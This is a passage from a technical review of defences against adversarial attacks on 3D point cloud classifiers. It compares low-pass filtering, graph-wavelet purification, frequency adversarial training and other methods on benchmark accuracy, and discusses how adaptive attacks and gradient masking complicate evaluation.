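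The Drop-200 results better isolate the effect of the filter and retraining because they do not involve SOR. LPF2 raises PointNet's accuracy from 33.03% to 68.52%. Naderi and colleagues attribute this to training on shapes without sharp corners, which teaches the network to do without the corners and edges that dropping attacks remove. But the projection also loses some points and repeats others, so LPF training resembles training on incomplete clouds, which could help by itself. On PointNet, adversarial training with Shift-L2 examples gave 65.79% under Drop-200, close to LPF2's result, without removing any high frequencies. On DGCNN, the same training lowered accuracy from 56.53% to 54.97%.

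LPF2's advantage over the other methods is less consistent on DGCNN:

| Defence | Clean | Shift-L2 | kNN | Drop-200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.22% | 0.00% | 19.23% | 56.53% |
| Random sampling | 81.53% | 51.06% | 41.20% | 23.79% |
| SOR | 88.67% | 76.61% | 55.93% | 58.99% |
| DUP-Net | 54.05% | 41.98% | 35.41% | 36.21% |
| IF-Defense | 89.17% | 85.49% | 82.28% | 73.31% |
| LPF1 | 91.38% | 78.97% | 84.04% | 80.19% |
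| LPF2 | 93.29% | 78.69% | 85.53% | 82.41% |

IF-Defense is clearly more accurate than LPF2 under Shift-L2 (85.49% against 78.69%) and also does better under both point-adding attacks. LPF2 adds only two percentage points to SOR's accuracy under Shift-L2, but 30 under the kNN attack, which makes points hard for SOR to find. On PointNet++, LPF2 is one percentage point behind IF-Defense under Shift-L2 and ahead of it under the other five attacks.

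The DGCNN table also shows that a cleaning method's effect can depend heavily on the classifier. DUP-Net barely affects PointNet's accuracy on clean shapes but lowers DGCNN's from 91.22% to 54.05%. This is probably because DUP-Net increases the number of points, so a point's 20 nearest neighbours cover a smaller patch of surface than in DGCNN's training data. Random sampling lowers DGCNN's accuracy further under Drop-200, because it removes another 500 points and leaves only 324.

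The clean accuracies need some caution. On PointNet++, LPF1 scores 76.17% on clean shapes but 83.31% under Shift-L2, and a defence should not do better on attacked shapes than on clean ones. Naderi and colleagues may have measured clean accuracy on unfiltered shapes, as they say they did in a separate experiment on training data. LPF1 was not trained on such shapes, whereas the attacked shapes were filtered before classification. If so, LPF2's 91.78% is its clean accuracy without the filter, and we don't know how much accuracy is lost by filtering every clean input. However, IF-Defense shows a smaller discrepancy of the same kind on PointNet, so there may be another cause.

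LPF2's lead over other defences is smaller on real scans. With PointNet on ScanObjectNN, it reaches 77.28% accuracy under Shift-L2, compared with 76.00% for IF-Defense and 75.73% for SOR. Its lead is larger under Drop-200, where it reaches 68.50% against 60.92% for IF-Defense. Its clean accuracy is 79.00%, compared with 79.17% without a defence. The paper gives the split sizes of the dataset's hardest variant, but Uy and colleagues' PointNet reached only 68.2% on that variant, so these figures may come from an easier one.

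To test the cut-off, Naderi and colleagues trained and tested LPF2 on PointNet with S set to 0, 4, 8, 12, 20, 50 and 100. For most attacks, accuracy peaked at S = 20. At very low values the objects all resembled spheres, and at high values more of the perturbation remained. Accuracy against Drop-200 instead peaked at S = 8 and rose again at 20. The run at S = 100 is a useful control because it includes the projection, the retraining and SOR but hardly any filtering, since the weight at degree 31 is still 0.95. Its lower accuracy is the best evidence in the paper that the filter itself contributes. Naderi and colleagues confirmed the choice of 20 on the same six attacks that they use for their main results, which may slightly inflate those results.

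LPF-Defense is fairly slow. On one graphics card, it took 73.9 milliseconds to preprocess a cloud, compared with 0.1 for random sampling, 2.6 for SOR, 13.7 for DUP-Net and 164 for IF-Defense.

### Low-pass training against GSDA++

Liu, Hu and Li follow their GSDA++ attack with a defence that closely resembles LPF2 but uses the GFT. They set the higher-frequency coefficients of each training shape to zero, rebuild the shape, and train the network from scratch on both the original and rebuilt shapes. At test time the network receives only the low-frequency part of each attacked cloud.

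How much they remove is unclear. They refer to the filter in the attack's penalty, which keeps the lowest 400 frequencies, but also say they remove the middle band, which would leave only the lowest 100.

The table compares this defence with three others from the same paper. It shows the share of attacks on PointNet that still succeeded, so lower is better.

| Defence | Geometry-aware | GSDA | GSDA++ |
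|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 67.6% | 81.0% | 83.9% |
| DUP-Net | 59.2% | 69.0% | 70.2% |
| IF-Defense | 38.7% | 50.3% | 53.6% |
| Low-pass training | 64.9% | 38.3% | 12.6% |

Results on PointNet++ and DGCNN were similar, with success rates of 69% and 71% for the geometry-aware attack, 40% and 34% for GSDA, and 9% and 11% for GSDA++. Training on filtered shapes barely changed clean accuracy, which went from 89.2% to 89.1% for PointNet and changed by no more than 0.4 points for any of the other four networks. Adding low-pass shapes to the training set therefore does not generally produce the 3.4-point gain that Naderi and colleagues report for PointNet.

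The defence works best against GSDA++ because its penalty pushes the attack into exactly the part of the spectrum that the filter deletes, provided the filter and the penalty use the same border. Against the geometry-aware attack, which has no such penalty, low-pass training does barely better than random sampling and much worse than IF-Defense.

Liu, Hu and Li attribute the weaker result to that attack not taking the spectrum into account. A more direct explanation is that more of its perturbation lies in the frequencies the filter keeps. The obvious attack to try next was the low-frequency attack AOF, which they tested against the other defences but not this one.

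They do not say whether they recomputed the attacks on the retrained networks. The high success rate of the geometry-aware attack suggests that they did, because in the same paper that attack transferred between networks in only 2% to 24% of cases. The attacker's gradients are less likely to have also passed through the filter. If they had, the attack would have shifted the perturbation to the lower frequencies, because changes to the upper ones would have had no effect.

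### Graph wavelets and PWaveP

A GFT filter cannot repair one part of an object without altering the rest. In the row of three points from the first section, suppose an attacker lifts the middle point by h. Removing the highest frequency leaves a displacement of (h/3, h/3, h/3). This lowers the middle point by 2h/3 but raises the two untouched ends by h/3 each. On a full cloud, a filter strong enough to flatten a disturbance on an airplane's wingtip also blurs its tail and engines.

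Graph wavelets keep track of where a change occurs. For each scale s one chooses a function gₛ(λ) that passes a band of frequencies and blocks those below and above it, and computes

ψₛ = Tₛ P,  with Tₛ = U gₛ(Λ) Uᵀ.

Each GFT coefficient corresponds to a pattern that covers the whole cloud, whereas row i of ψₛ describes how the shape varies around point i at scale s. The simplest case to work out by hand is g(λ) = λ, which makes T the Laplacian L, although it isn't a proper wavelet because it blocks only low frequencies. Lifting one point in a long row by h then gives 2h at that point, −h at each of its two neighbours and 0 everywhere else.

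PWaveP, proposed by Li and colleagues, applies this transform to a graph that links each point to its 20 nearest neighbours. It needs no training and leaves the classifier unchanged. Its bands use the "Mexican hat" wavelet, which matched or outperformed the Meyer wavelet in their comparison. The defence never modifies the separate low-pass term, which holds the rough outline.

The next task is to find suspicious points. PWaveP runs the cloud through the classifier and treats the predicted category as if it were correct. It then computes the gradient G of a loss with two terms, the usual classification loss and 0.002 times the size of the features at a chosen layer. In wavelet form this gradient is TₛG, and each point receives the score

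scoreᵢ = Σ ‖(TₛG)ᵢ‖ + (dᵢ − d̄)²

The sum runs over the finer half of the scales, and dᵢ is again the average distance to the neighbours. A point scores highly if small changes in the fine detail around it would strongly affect the loss, or if its spacing is unusual.

The gradient of the classification term almost vanishes when an attack makes the network very confident in a wrong answer. The feature term still provides a gradient, but the best layer for it varied with the attack and the dataset. Li and colleagues advise choosing the layer on a small validation set.

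PWaveP deletes the 1% of points with the highest scores, about 10 out of 1,024. For the next 9%, about 92 points, it finds the scale at which each point's gradient is largest and sets the wavelet coefficient at that scale to zero. It then rebuilds the cloud. Because the transform stores several overlapping coefficients for each point, zeroing one removes only part of the local detail. PWaveP uses the same percentages on unattacked shapes, and cleaning them lowers accuracy by about 1%. Deleting more than 1% of the points lowered accuracy and distorted the shape more.

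Li and colleagues compare PWaveP with a plain GFT filter that keeps all patterns up to a cut-off they chose by search. The table lists PWaveP's accuracy on ModelNet40 first, then the plain filter's. The HiT-ADV attack hides deformations in strongly curved parts of an object, and Eidos is another attack designed to be hard to see.

| Attack | PointNet | PointNet++ | DGCNN | CurveNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
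| Eidos | 83.8% / 82.4% | 89.8% / 85.0% | 82.3% / 82.3% | 88.0% / 86.4% |
| Geometry-aware | 80.2% / 70.6% | 85.1% / 80.2% | 74.5% / 77.2% | 82.6% / 76.3% |
| GSDA | 76.9% / 78.1% | 89.1% / 84.0% | 87.1% / 84.0% | 87.6% / 88.4% |
| HiT-ADV | 66.5% / 60.1% | 82.1% / 72.0% | 77.0% / 63.2% | 82.5% / 77.2% |
| Shape-invariant | 75.5% / 68.4% | 83.7% / 78.4% | 74.5% / 75.7% | 85.4% / 78.7% |

Without a defence, accuracy was below 8% in every case. Across the 20 combinations, accuracy averaged 81.7% with PWaveP, 77.4% with the plain filter and 69.7% with SOR. Acting on selected points therefore gave a moderate gain over filtering the whole cloud. The plain filter did worst under HiT-ADV on three of the four networks. Its deformations are probably smoother than the changes other attacks make, which would leave more of them below the cut-off. On ShapeNet, a second collection of CAD models, PWaveP's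 accuracy ranged from 72.9% to 98.7%.

SOR also does surprisingly well in these tests, restoring PointNet to 69.4% accuracy under GSDA. In contrast, Liu, Hu and Li found that 73% of GSDA attacks on PointNet still succeeded after 10% of the points were removed as outliers. The two papers evidently ran the attack with different settings, so accuracy after cleaning cannot be compared between them.

Purification should bring a cloud closer to its original shape. Li and colleagues tested this on ModelNet40 by measuring the Chamfer distance between the original clouds and those altered by the shape-invariant attack, before and after cleaning. PWaveP reduced the distance from 0.00152 to 0.00143 for clouds made to fool DGCNN, and from 0.00058 to 0.00054 for those made to fool PointNet, so more than 90% of the distortion remained by this measure. The plain filter increased the DGCNN distance to 0.00271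 but gave slightly higher accuracy than PWaveP. Ada3Diff, a diffusion-based purifier, reduced it to 0.00061, but its accuracy was only about one point above PWaveP's.

Accuracy can therefore recover while most of the perturbation remains. PWaveP and the plain filter seem to work mainly by disrupting a finely balanced attack, which any other suitable disturbance might also do. Li and colleagues' argument that attacks concentrate in high frequencies is not needed to explain these results. Li and colleagues point out that accuracy was highest when they set the selected coefficients to zero instead of shrinking them. That supports removing those coefficients, but they searched for suspicious coefficients only in the finer scales, so the test could not have revealed a perturbation at coarser ones.

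All five attacks had full access to the classifier but not to PWaveP, so the setting Li and colleagues call white-box is white-box only for the classifier. An attacker who knew PWaveP's scoring rule could try to steer it towards harmless points, spread the perturbation so that no point stood out, or make changes smooth enough to fall in the low-pass term. Li and colleagues tested none of these attacks. In a separate test, they applied the defence without access to the classifier's gradients and estimated them from its outputs. Accuracy fell by 5.2 points on average, and by as much as 19 points on PointNet++.

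Li and colleagues report how PWaveP's computation grows with the number of points n, but they give no measured times, so its speed cannot be compared with the 74 milliseconds of LPF-Defense or the 164 of IF-Defense. Computing all the patterns in U takes on the order of n³ operations, or about a billion for 1,024 points. PWaveP avoids this by approximating each gₛ with a polynomial in L, which needs only repeated multiplication by a matrix that is mostly zeros. With a polynomial of degree 30 and roughly 20,000 links, one pass takes on the order of 600,000 operations, though the method needs several passes. The approximation sometimes gave higher accuracy than the exact calculation, and Li and colleagues suggest this may be because the filter is smoother. PWaveP must also compute a gradient through the classifier for every input, attacked or not.

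## Trials of training on frequency-altered shapes

Filters and other purifiers have to process every cloud before classification. Adversarial training avoids this extra step by training the network on shapes that an attack has altered to fool it, so that it learns to classify perturbed shapes correctly. Frequency Adversarial Training (FAT) applies the same idea to separate frequency bands. Its tests measured robustness to common corruptions but not to attacks, so the attack results in this section come from methods that do not use frequencies.

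### Adversarial training on coordinates

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on clean shapes small. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss small after an attack:

minimise over θ the average of  max L(θ, P + Δ, y)

Here L is the loss, y is the correct category, and the maximum is over all displacements Δ within a budget. For each batch, PGD holds the weights fixed and finds a displacement of each shape that raises the loss. The optimiser then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the displaced shapes. PGD starts again with every batch because the old displacements lose their effect as the weights change. One PGD step takes about as long as one ordinary training step, so training with ten PGD steps per batch takes roughly eleven times as long as ordinary training.

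Sun and colleagues (2021), cited by Miao and colleagues, studied adversarial training for point clouds and pre-training on self-supervised tasks, which don't need category labels. *Benchmarking and Analyzing Robust Point Cloud Recognition* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2023) makes a broader comparison. Because attackers can add, remove or shift points, it proposes hybrid training, which uses all three kinds of attack. Ji, Wang and colleagues divide the training shapes in each category equally among an attack that adds 200 points, one that removes 300, and one that shifts points (PGD with a cap of 0.20), and add the attacked shapes to the training set. This suggests that they made the attacked shapes once, in advance, instead of renewing them as the network learned. They mention that training takes significantly more resources but give no figures.

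Ji and colleagues tested eight networks against 11 attacks on ModelNet40. Without a defence, accuracy under attack averaged 67.06%. SOR raised it to 75.19%, IF-Defense to 78.4% and hybrid training to 79.35%. Their best defence reached 83.45% by combining hybrid training with SOR and ConvONet, the network that rebuilds the surface in their version of IF-Defense.

The average for hybrid training is doubtful because some IF-Defense results were probably entered under hybrid training by mistake. For four of the networks (PCT, CurveNet, RPC and GDANet), the accuracies under the kNN attack and AdvPC match those of IF-Defense to the second decimal place. Under PGD, these four score between 39% and 54%, similar to their scores with IF-Defense, although PGD was one of the attacks used in training. The other four networks (PointNet, PointNet++, DGCNN and PointConv) score between 77% and 81%, and the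 table averages only these.

| Attack | No defence | Hybrid training | Hybrid training, SOR and ConvONet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 19.7% | 79.8% | 72.8% |
| Point dropping | 70.2% | 84.0% | 82.7% |
| AOF | 57.2% | 75.8% | 82.9% |
| kNN | 60.3% | 75.4% | 86.3% |
| Shape-invariant | 31.2% | 54.4% | 79.3% |

Hybrid training works best against the attacks it includes. Adding the two cleaning steps slightly lowers accuracy under those attacks but raises it by 25 percentage points under the shape-invariant attack. Hybrid training also helps against the low-frequency attack AOF, although none of its training examples targets low frequencies.

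Ji and colleagues computed all of these attacks on a single undefended PointNet and then transferred them to the defended networks, because real attackers seldom have access to the network they want to fool. The 83.45% figure therefore applies to attackers who know neither the trained weights nor the defence. The attacks still transferred well to undefended networks, and PGD reduced PointConv's accuracy to 9.8%.

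### Frequency Adversarial Training

In their Fourier study, Miao and colleagues found that networks more sensitive to a frequency band tended to do worse under corruptions in that band. They designed FAT to reduce sensitivity in both bands at once. For each training shape P with GFT coefficients P̂, it minimises a sum of three losses:

L(P) + max L( U(P̂ + εₕ) ) + max L( U(P̂ + εₗ) )

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean shape. In the second, εₕ perturbs the upper 924 frequencies and is computed with PGD to raise the loss. In the third, εₗ perturbs the lowest 100 frequencies and comes from AOF. The limits are 0.3 for εₕ and 0.5 for εₗ.

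Because the GFT preserves l2 length, perturbing all 1,024 coefficients under one l2 limit would be the same as ordinary adversarial training. FAT's novelty is that it divides the coefficients into bands, each with its own perturbation and limit.

For a network equally sensitive to all frequencies, the most damaging small displacement has 9.8% of its energy in the lowest 100 frequencies, so its low-frequency part is 31% as long as the whole displacement. If the total length is 0.5, the low-frequency part has a length of about 0.16. FAT can apply the whole 0.5 to low frequencies, so the network learns from low-frequency changes about three times as large.

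These figures assume that the limits are l2 lengths, but Miao and colleagues do not say which norm they used or how they confined PGD to the upper band. If the network were equally sensitive across the spectrum, even plain PGD would put most of its energy in that band, so the high-frequency examples may differ little from those of coordinate training.

FAT also borrows AdvProp, which changes how the network normalises its features. In batch normalisation, a layer subtracts each feature's average over the current batch and divides by its standard deviation. Suppose a feature averages 2 on clean shapes and 4 on perturbed ones. In an evenly mixed batch the layer subtracts 3, which is neither group's average. AdvProp keeps separate statistics for each kind of input, while the groups share the other weights. FAT has three sets of statistics, for clean, high-frequency and low-frequency examples.

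The kind of input is unknown at deployment, so the network has to use one set of normalisation values for all inputs. Miao and colleagues do not say which set they used, but the clean one is the obvious choice. If so, the network was never trained on perturbed shapes with the normalisation it uses when deployed. This could make FAT weaker against attacks than ordinary adversarial training, even if it is better under corruptions.

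### Results under common corruptions

The main test is ModelNet-C, which has seven types of corruption, each at five levels of severity. For each type, the network's error ratio is the sum of its error rates over the five levels divided by the same sum for a DGCNN trained in the ordinary way. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the seven ratios, so lower is better and the DGCNN scores 1.000.

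| Network | Ordinary training | Coordinate adversarial training | FAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGCNN | 1.000 | 0.926 | 0.825 |
| PointNet | 1.422 | 1.372 | 1.237 |
| PCT | 0.925 | 0.976 | 0.907 |
| GDANet | 0.892 | 0.960 | 0.850 |

Frequency adversarial training (FAT) gives the lowest mean corruption error on all four networks, while coordinate adversarial training gives PCT and GDANet a higher error than ordinary training. FAT lowers accuracy on clean shapes by 0.1 (DGCNN) to 1.0 (PCT) percentage points. With FAT, DGCNN's average accuracy under corruption rises from 76.4% to 81.5%. About half of that gain comes from jitter, where accuracy rises from 68.4% to 85.7%.

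PCT shows how uneven the effect can be:

| Corruption | Error ratio, ordinary | Error ratio, FAT | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, FAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jitter | 0.870 | 0.345 | 72.5% | 89.1% |
| Points added in one area | 1.385 | 0.920 | 61.9% | 74.7% |
| Rotation | 1.042 | 1.009 | 77.6% | 78.3% |
| Scaling | 0.872 | 1.085 | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Points added across the object | 0.780 | 0.912 | 77.0% | 73.1% |
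| Points dropped in one area | 1.000 | 1.237 | 79.3% | 74.4% |
| Points dropped across the object | 0.528 | 0.843 | 86.9% | 79.1% |

PCT does worse on four of the seven corruptions. The ratios exaggerate some changes because they divide by the ordinary DGCNN's errors, which are few under scaling. A loss of two percentage points under scaling raises PCT's ratio by 0.21, while the same loss under jitter would raise it by only 0.06. When points are missing across the object, accuracy falls by almost eight percentage points, which is substantial by either measure. Coordinate adversarial training gives an even lower accuracy for that corruption, 77.4%, so the loss is probably a side effect of adversarial training in general, not of the frequency bands.

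Averaged over the six corruptions other than jitter, the ratio falls from 1.00 to 0.89 on DGCNN and from 1.55 to 1.38 on PointNet, but rises from 0.93 to 1.00 on PCT and from 0.90 to 0.92 on GDANet. FAT's advantage on PCT and GDANet, which start with the lowest mCE, therefore comes entirely from jitter. Miao and colleagues do not report results for training on randomly jittered shapes, which would be a useful control and adds almost no computation.

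They combined FAT with existing augmentation methods, which vary the training shapes without an attack. WOLFMix deforms parts of objects and then blends pieces of two objects into one cloud. Alone, it lowers GDANet's mCE from 0.892 to 0.601, a far larger improvement than FAT alone achieves. Adding FAT lowers the mCE further, to 0.537, which was the best result on ModelNet-C at the time, according to Miao and colleagues. The whole gain from adding FAT again comes from jitter, where the ratio falls from 0.937 to 0.418. The ratio rises from 0.428 to 0.530 for rotation and from 0.968 to 1.138 for scaling, and falls slightly for missing and added points.

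How much FAT helps also depends on which corruptions a benchmark contains. It lowers PCT's mCE by only 0.018 on ModelNet-C, but from 0.959 to 0.699 on ModelNet40-C, whose 15 corruptions include several kinds of noise. The gains are smaller on corrupted ScanObjectNN scans, where FAT lowers mCE from 1.000 to 0.933 for DGCNN and from 1.354 to 1.254 for PointNet. Coordinate adversarial training instead raises DGCNN's mCE to 1.062.

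Miao and colleagues give no error bars for these comparisons because repeating so many methods would have taken too many resources. The larger changes under jitter are too consistent across networks to be due to chance, but differences of 0.01 or 0.02 in mCE may be. Their supplementary experiments add two corruption datasets, another network and another augmentation method. None of the experiments tests FAT against an attacker, so they do not show whether it resists the two attacks whose output it trains on, though it may well do so.

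### The contribution of each band

Miao and colleagues trained PointNet with parts of FAT removed to find out which parts matter. The last three columns give the error ratio for each corruption.

| Training | Clean accuracy | mCE | Jitter | Rotation | Scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.7% | 1.422 | 0.642 | 1.902 | 1.266 |
| High-frequency examples only | 89.0% | 1.306 | 0.373 | 1.614 | 1.734 |
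| Low-frequency examples only | 90.6% | 1.317 | 0.519 | 1.702 | 1.234 |
| Perturbations not divided into bands | 90.4% | 1.310 | 0.516 | 1.679 | 1.351 |
| Both bands, without AdvProp | 88.5% | 1.263 | 0.411 | 1.470 | 1.926 |
| Full FAT | 90.2% | 1.237 | 0.370 | 1.553 | 1.606 |

Miao and colleagues point out that high-frequency examples help more against jitter and low-frequency ones more against scaling, as their sensitivity analysis would suggest. The evidence on scaling is weak, because low-frequency examples raise accuracy by only about 0.3 percentage points over ordinary training. Most of the difference between the two kinds of example arises because high-frequency ones clearly lower accuracy under scaling.

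Rotation does not fit the explanation. Its energy is concentrated at low frequencies, so training on low-frequency examples should help more, but training on high-frequency examples lowers the error ratio further (1.614 compared with 1.702). A broader effect of adversarial training, such as making the classifier less sensitive to displacements of any kind, would explain this better than a separate effect in each band.

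Using both bands lowers mCE more than using either one alone. However, full FAT creates two perturbed copies of each shape, while the version without bands seems to create only one, so the better result may come partly from the extra examples. Training with two coordinate attacks and three sets of normalisation statistics would separate the effect of the extra examples from that of the bands. In this experiment, removing AdvProp lowers clean accuracy to 88.5% and has a smaller effect on mCE.

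### The generalisation theorem

Miao and colleagues also prove a theorem that links robustness to perturbed coefficients with accuracy on data that differ from the training data. It has three main assumptions:

- The loss always lies between 0 and some maximum M.
- For every possible input, changing the coefficients by a length of at most δ changes the loss by at most ε.
- The new data are close to the training data. More precisely, one can match the two distributions so that the average distance between matched coefficients, in the sense of a p-th power mean, is at most η, with η smaller than δ.

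Under these assumptions, the average loss on the new data exceeds the average loss on the training sample by at most about

ε · (1 − (η/δ)ᵖ) + M · (η/δ)ᵖ

plus terms that shrink as the training sample grows and that hold with a chosen probability. The proof matches each new shape with a training shape. A fraction of at most (η/δ)ᵖ of the pairs can be more than δ apart, since otherwise the average distance would exceed η. The loss can differ by up to M for those pairs and by at most ε for the rest.

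The bound is useful only if η is much smaller than δ. With p = 2, M = 4 and ε = 0.1, if η is half of δ, up to a quarter of the pairs may be too far apart, and the loss may rise by as much as 1.08. If the loss was near zero to begin with, that rise would reduce the probability of the correct category to about 34%. If η is instead a tenth of δ, the loss rises by at most 0.14.

Real corruptions can easily exceed the limits used in training. By the earlier estimate, a typical cloud of 1,024 points has a length of about √307, or 17.5. Scaling it by 3% produces a displacement of 0.53, which exceeds the training limit of 0.5 if that limit is an l2 length. The theorem also assumes that matched shapes have coefficients for the same patterns, but the GFT gives each cloud its own patterns, and a cloud with missing points has fewer of them.

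If every cloud shared one fixed set of patterns, distances between coefficients would equal distances between coordinates when p = 2. The theorem would then hold in the same form for coordinate adversarial training, so it gives no reason to prefer frequencies. The theorem also adds no guarantee against attacks shorter than δ, because the second assumption already limits their effect to ε.

That assumption is also much stronger than anything training establishes. The theorem requires a limit for every perturbation of every input, but FAT only lowers the loss for perturbations that PGD and AOF find on the training shapes. Miao and colleagues do not estimate ε for a trained network. The theorem explains why robustness to perturbations could carry over to corruptions, but it does not predict the ModelNet-C results.

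### Mixing shapes by their spherical harmonics

*PSMix* (2026) alters training shapes by mixing the spherical-harmonic coefficients of two shapes, without adding an adversarial perturbation to their points. This is meant to preserve the overall structure while varying the details. Mixing point coordinates instead can produce physically unrealistic objects, such as a cloud with half a chair and half a lamp.

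Spherical harmonics suit this purpose better than the GFT because their patterns are the same for every shape, but the coefficients still depend on orientation. Turning an object about its centre redistributes the coefficients within each degree without changing the degree's total energy. Two identical chairs facing different ways therefore have different coefficients, and averaging these would blur the chair. *PSMix* accounts for rotation in its mixing, and also searches for rotations that are difficult for the network and trains on them.

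*PSMix* claims the best robustness to corruptions so far on ModelNet-C and ScanObjectNN-C, and further gains when combined with methods that mix coordinates. But the adversarial part of the method chooses only an orientation, so it does not train the network on points that an attacker has shifted individually.

### Recent defences that do not use frequency

Two recent methods change the training without any reference to frequency, and their developers did test them against attackers. *Multimodal Robust Prompt Distillation for 3D Point Cloud Models* (Gu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) presents one of them, MRPD. It starts from a large model that relates point clouds to images and text, and trains only short sets of additional inputs, known as prompts. Three frozen or partly frozen "teacher" networks guide the training: one for depth images of the object, one for the category names, and a stronger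 point cloud network. MRPD ignores a teacher on any shape where the correct category is not among that teacher's top predictions. The teachers are needed only during training.

Gu and colleagues introduce MRPD as an alternative to compute-intensive adversarial examples, but they train it on a mixture of clean shapes and shapes attacked with PGD. The table compares MRPD's accuracy on ModelNet40 with that of adversarial training. The direct attacks use the gradients of the network under test, and the transferred attacks were computed on PointNet++.

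| Attack | Adversarial training, direct | MRPD, direct | Adversarial training, transferred | MRPD, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.95% | 90.52% | 89.95% | 90.52% |
| PGD | 88.01% | 89.14% | 89.42% | 89.55% |
| kNN | 85.70% | 87.88% | 82.13% | 84.52% |
| Xiang and colleagues' shifting attack | 68.15% | 80.79% | 74.03% | 77.84% |
| Point dropping | 72.45% | 78.32% | 77.67% | 83.51% |
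| AOF | 54.74% | 54.86% | 38.09% | 36.22% |
| AdvPC | 32.62% | 39.99% | 29.34% | 26.42% |

The high accuracy under PGD mostly reflects a weak attack. Under the same attack, an undefended PointNet++ still classified 89.79% of shapes correctly, compared with 48.2% under PGD in Jung and colleagues' experiments.

MRPD does much worse against AOF and AdvPC. Under direct AOF attacks it beats adversarial training by 0.12 percentage points, or about three of the 2,468 test shapes, and under transferred AOF attacks it does slightly worse than adversarial training. Training on PGD examples, with or without the three teachers, therefore leaves a large weakness to low-frequency perturbations. This supports including AOF examples in training, as FAT does, although Gu and colleagues did not test FAT. AdvPC does even more damage and is not restricted to low frequencies, so defending against low-frequency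 perturbations alone would not be enough.

For six of the eight attacks that Gu and colleagues tested, the transferred version also lowered MRPD's accuracy more than the direct version did. An attacker with full access to the network could use the transferred clouds too, so MRPD's accuracy against that attacker cannot be higher than in the transfer test. For AOF, this limit is 36.22%, well below the 54.86% measured under direct attack. The direct attacks evidently missed many perturbations that work, perhaps because their settings were too weak or because the gradients were a poor guide. Using the lower of the two accuracies for each attack, MRPD averages 65.0% and adversarial training 60.9%, which reduces MRPD's lead from seven percentage points to four.

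Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *3D-ANC*, use no adversarial examples in training. They observe that networks often give similar categories, such as desks and tables, overlapping features, so a small change can move a shape across the boundary between them. The last layer of an ordinary classifier learns a vector for each category. 3D-ANC instead arranges these vectors so that the angle between any two is the same and as large as possible. With K categories, the cosine of this angle is −1/(K − 1). Three vectors would be 120° apart, and the 40 for ModelNet40 are about 91.5° apart.

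Training pulls each shape's features towards the vector for its category. These vectors can rotate together as the network learns, which helps when some categories have many more examples than others. After ten rounds of training, a second loss also pulls features towards the average for their own category and pushes them away from the nearest average for another category. The method runs statistical outlier removal (SOR) on each cloud before classifying it.

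Across five attacks on ModelNet40, average accuracy rises from 27.2% to 80.9% for DGCNN and from 39.5% to 78.8% for PointNet. SOR alone raises DGCNN's average only to 31.4%, so it accounts for little of the gain. DGCNN's accuracy on clean shapes also rises slightly, from 88.9% to 90.9%.

3D-ANC's results are less consistent under attacks that preserve the shape's appearance. On DGCNN, it reaches 80.4% under the kNN attack but only 31.9% under the geometry-aware attack and 28.4% under the shape-invariant one. Other defences in the same test do better against the last two. A diffusion-based purifier reaches 61.4% under the geometry-aware attack, and PointCutMix, which trains on mixtures of two shapes, reaches 41.9% under the shape-invariant attack. Wide gaps between categories help only if small shifts of the points cause small changes in the features. Nothing in 3D-ANC's training limits those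 changes directly, whereas manifold-aligned regularisation, the training method of Alonso and colleagues, is meant to do so. Huang and colleagues used nine attacks, none of which works on frequencies, so 3D-ANC's accuracy under AOF is unknown.

Results for adversarial training vary so much between papers that it is an unreliable baseline for comparing defences. Gu and colleagues find that it raises average accuracy under direct attack from 21.1% to 65.9%. Huang and colleagues find that it lowers PointNet's average from 39.5% to 25.3%, with only 15.1% of shapes classified correctly under the same kind of attack that produced the training examples. The two teams used different networks, attack settings and training procedures. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned an existing classifier, while the baseline of Gu and colleagues adds 40,960 parameters, the size of one final layer for 40 categories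 and 1,024 features, to a large pre-trained model. A defence that beats adversarial training by a wide margin in one paper is therefore not necessarily better than one that barely matches it in another.

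## Tests by attackers who know the defence

In most of the trials above, researchers computed an attack on an undefended classifier, applied the defence to the finished clouds and counted how many the classifier then labelled correctly. An attacker who knew about the defence would use an adaptive attack, which includes the defence in the optimisation and looks for a perturbation that survives it. In the 2026 comparison by Jung and colleagues, PointNet with DUP-Net averaged 72.3% accuracy over 11 fixed attacks, but an adaptive attack had already reduced accuracy with the same defence to 0% in 2020.

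### Why accuracy under a fixed attack can mislead

A classifier's worst-case accuracy is the share of test clouds for which no perturbation within the budget causes an error. Accuracy under any single attack is never lower than this and is usually higher, because the attack can miss perturbations that work. Averaging over several attacks inflates the figure further. With APC, the purifier that Jung and colleagues propose, PointNet averages 84.7% over the 11 attacks but scores 79.4% under point dropping. An attacker who can choose among the 11 for each cloud would therefore reduce accuracy to at most 79.4%, and lower if different attacks fool different clouds.

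A defence can also make attacks fail without removing any errors, which is called gradient masking or gradient obfuscation. Suppose it rounds every coordinate to the nearest multiple of 0.02. A tiny movement almost never changes the rounded value, so the gradient of the loss is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. But the adversarial clouds still exist, because shifting a coordinate by exactly 0.04 also shifts its rounded value by 0.04.

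Two signs of gradient masking are that an attack stops improving as its budget grows, and that an attack computed on a different network does more damage than one computed on the defended network itself, despite using less information. MRPD showed the second sign under six of eight attacks.

*PointDP* (Sun, Nie and colleagues, 2022) contains another likely case of false robustness. Most attacks reduced the undefended networks to 0% accuracy, but DGCNN kept 64% under PGD with an l2 budget. Sun, Nie and colleagues credit DGCNN's changing neighbour graph, which they think discards outlying points. The gradient may instead have failed to account for changes in which points are neighbours. In Jung and colleagues' tests, the Carlini-Wagner attack, which also penalises l2 length, left DGCNN with only 4.3% accuracy, so the 64% is probably not real robustness.

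### Two tools for adaptive attacks

Researchers working on images met this problem first. As *On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks* recounts, Athalye and colleagues (2018) argued that most image defences of the time only obscured gradients and gave a false sense of security. Tramèr and colleagues (2020) later broke more image defences, including ME-Net, with attacks designed for each one. ME-Net cleans images in a way that resembles how DUP-Net cleans point clouds. Since then, a convincing test of a defence has had to include an attack built against that defence.

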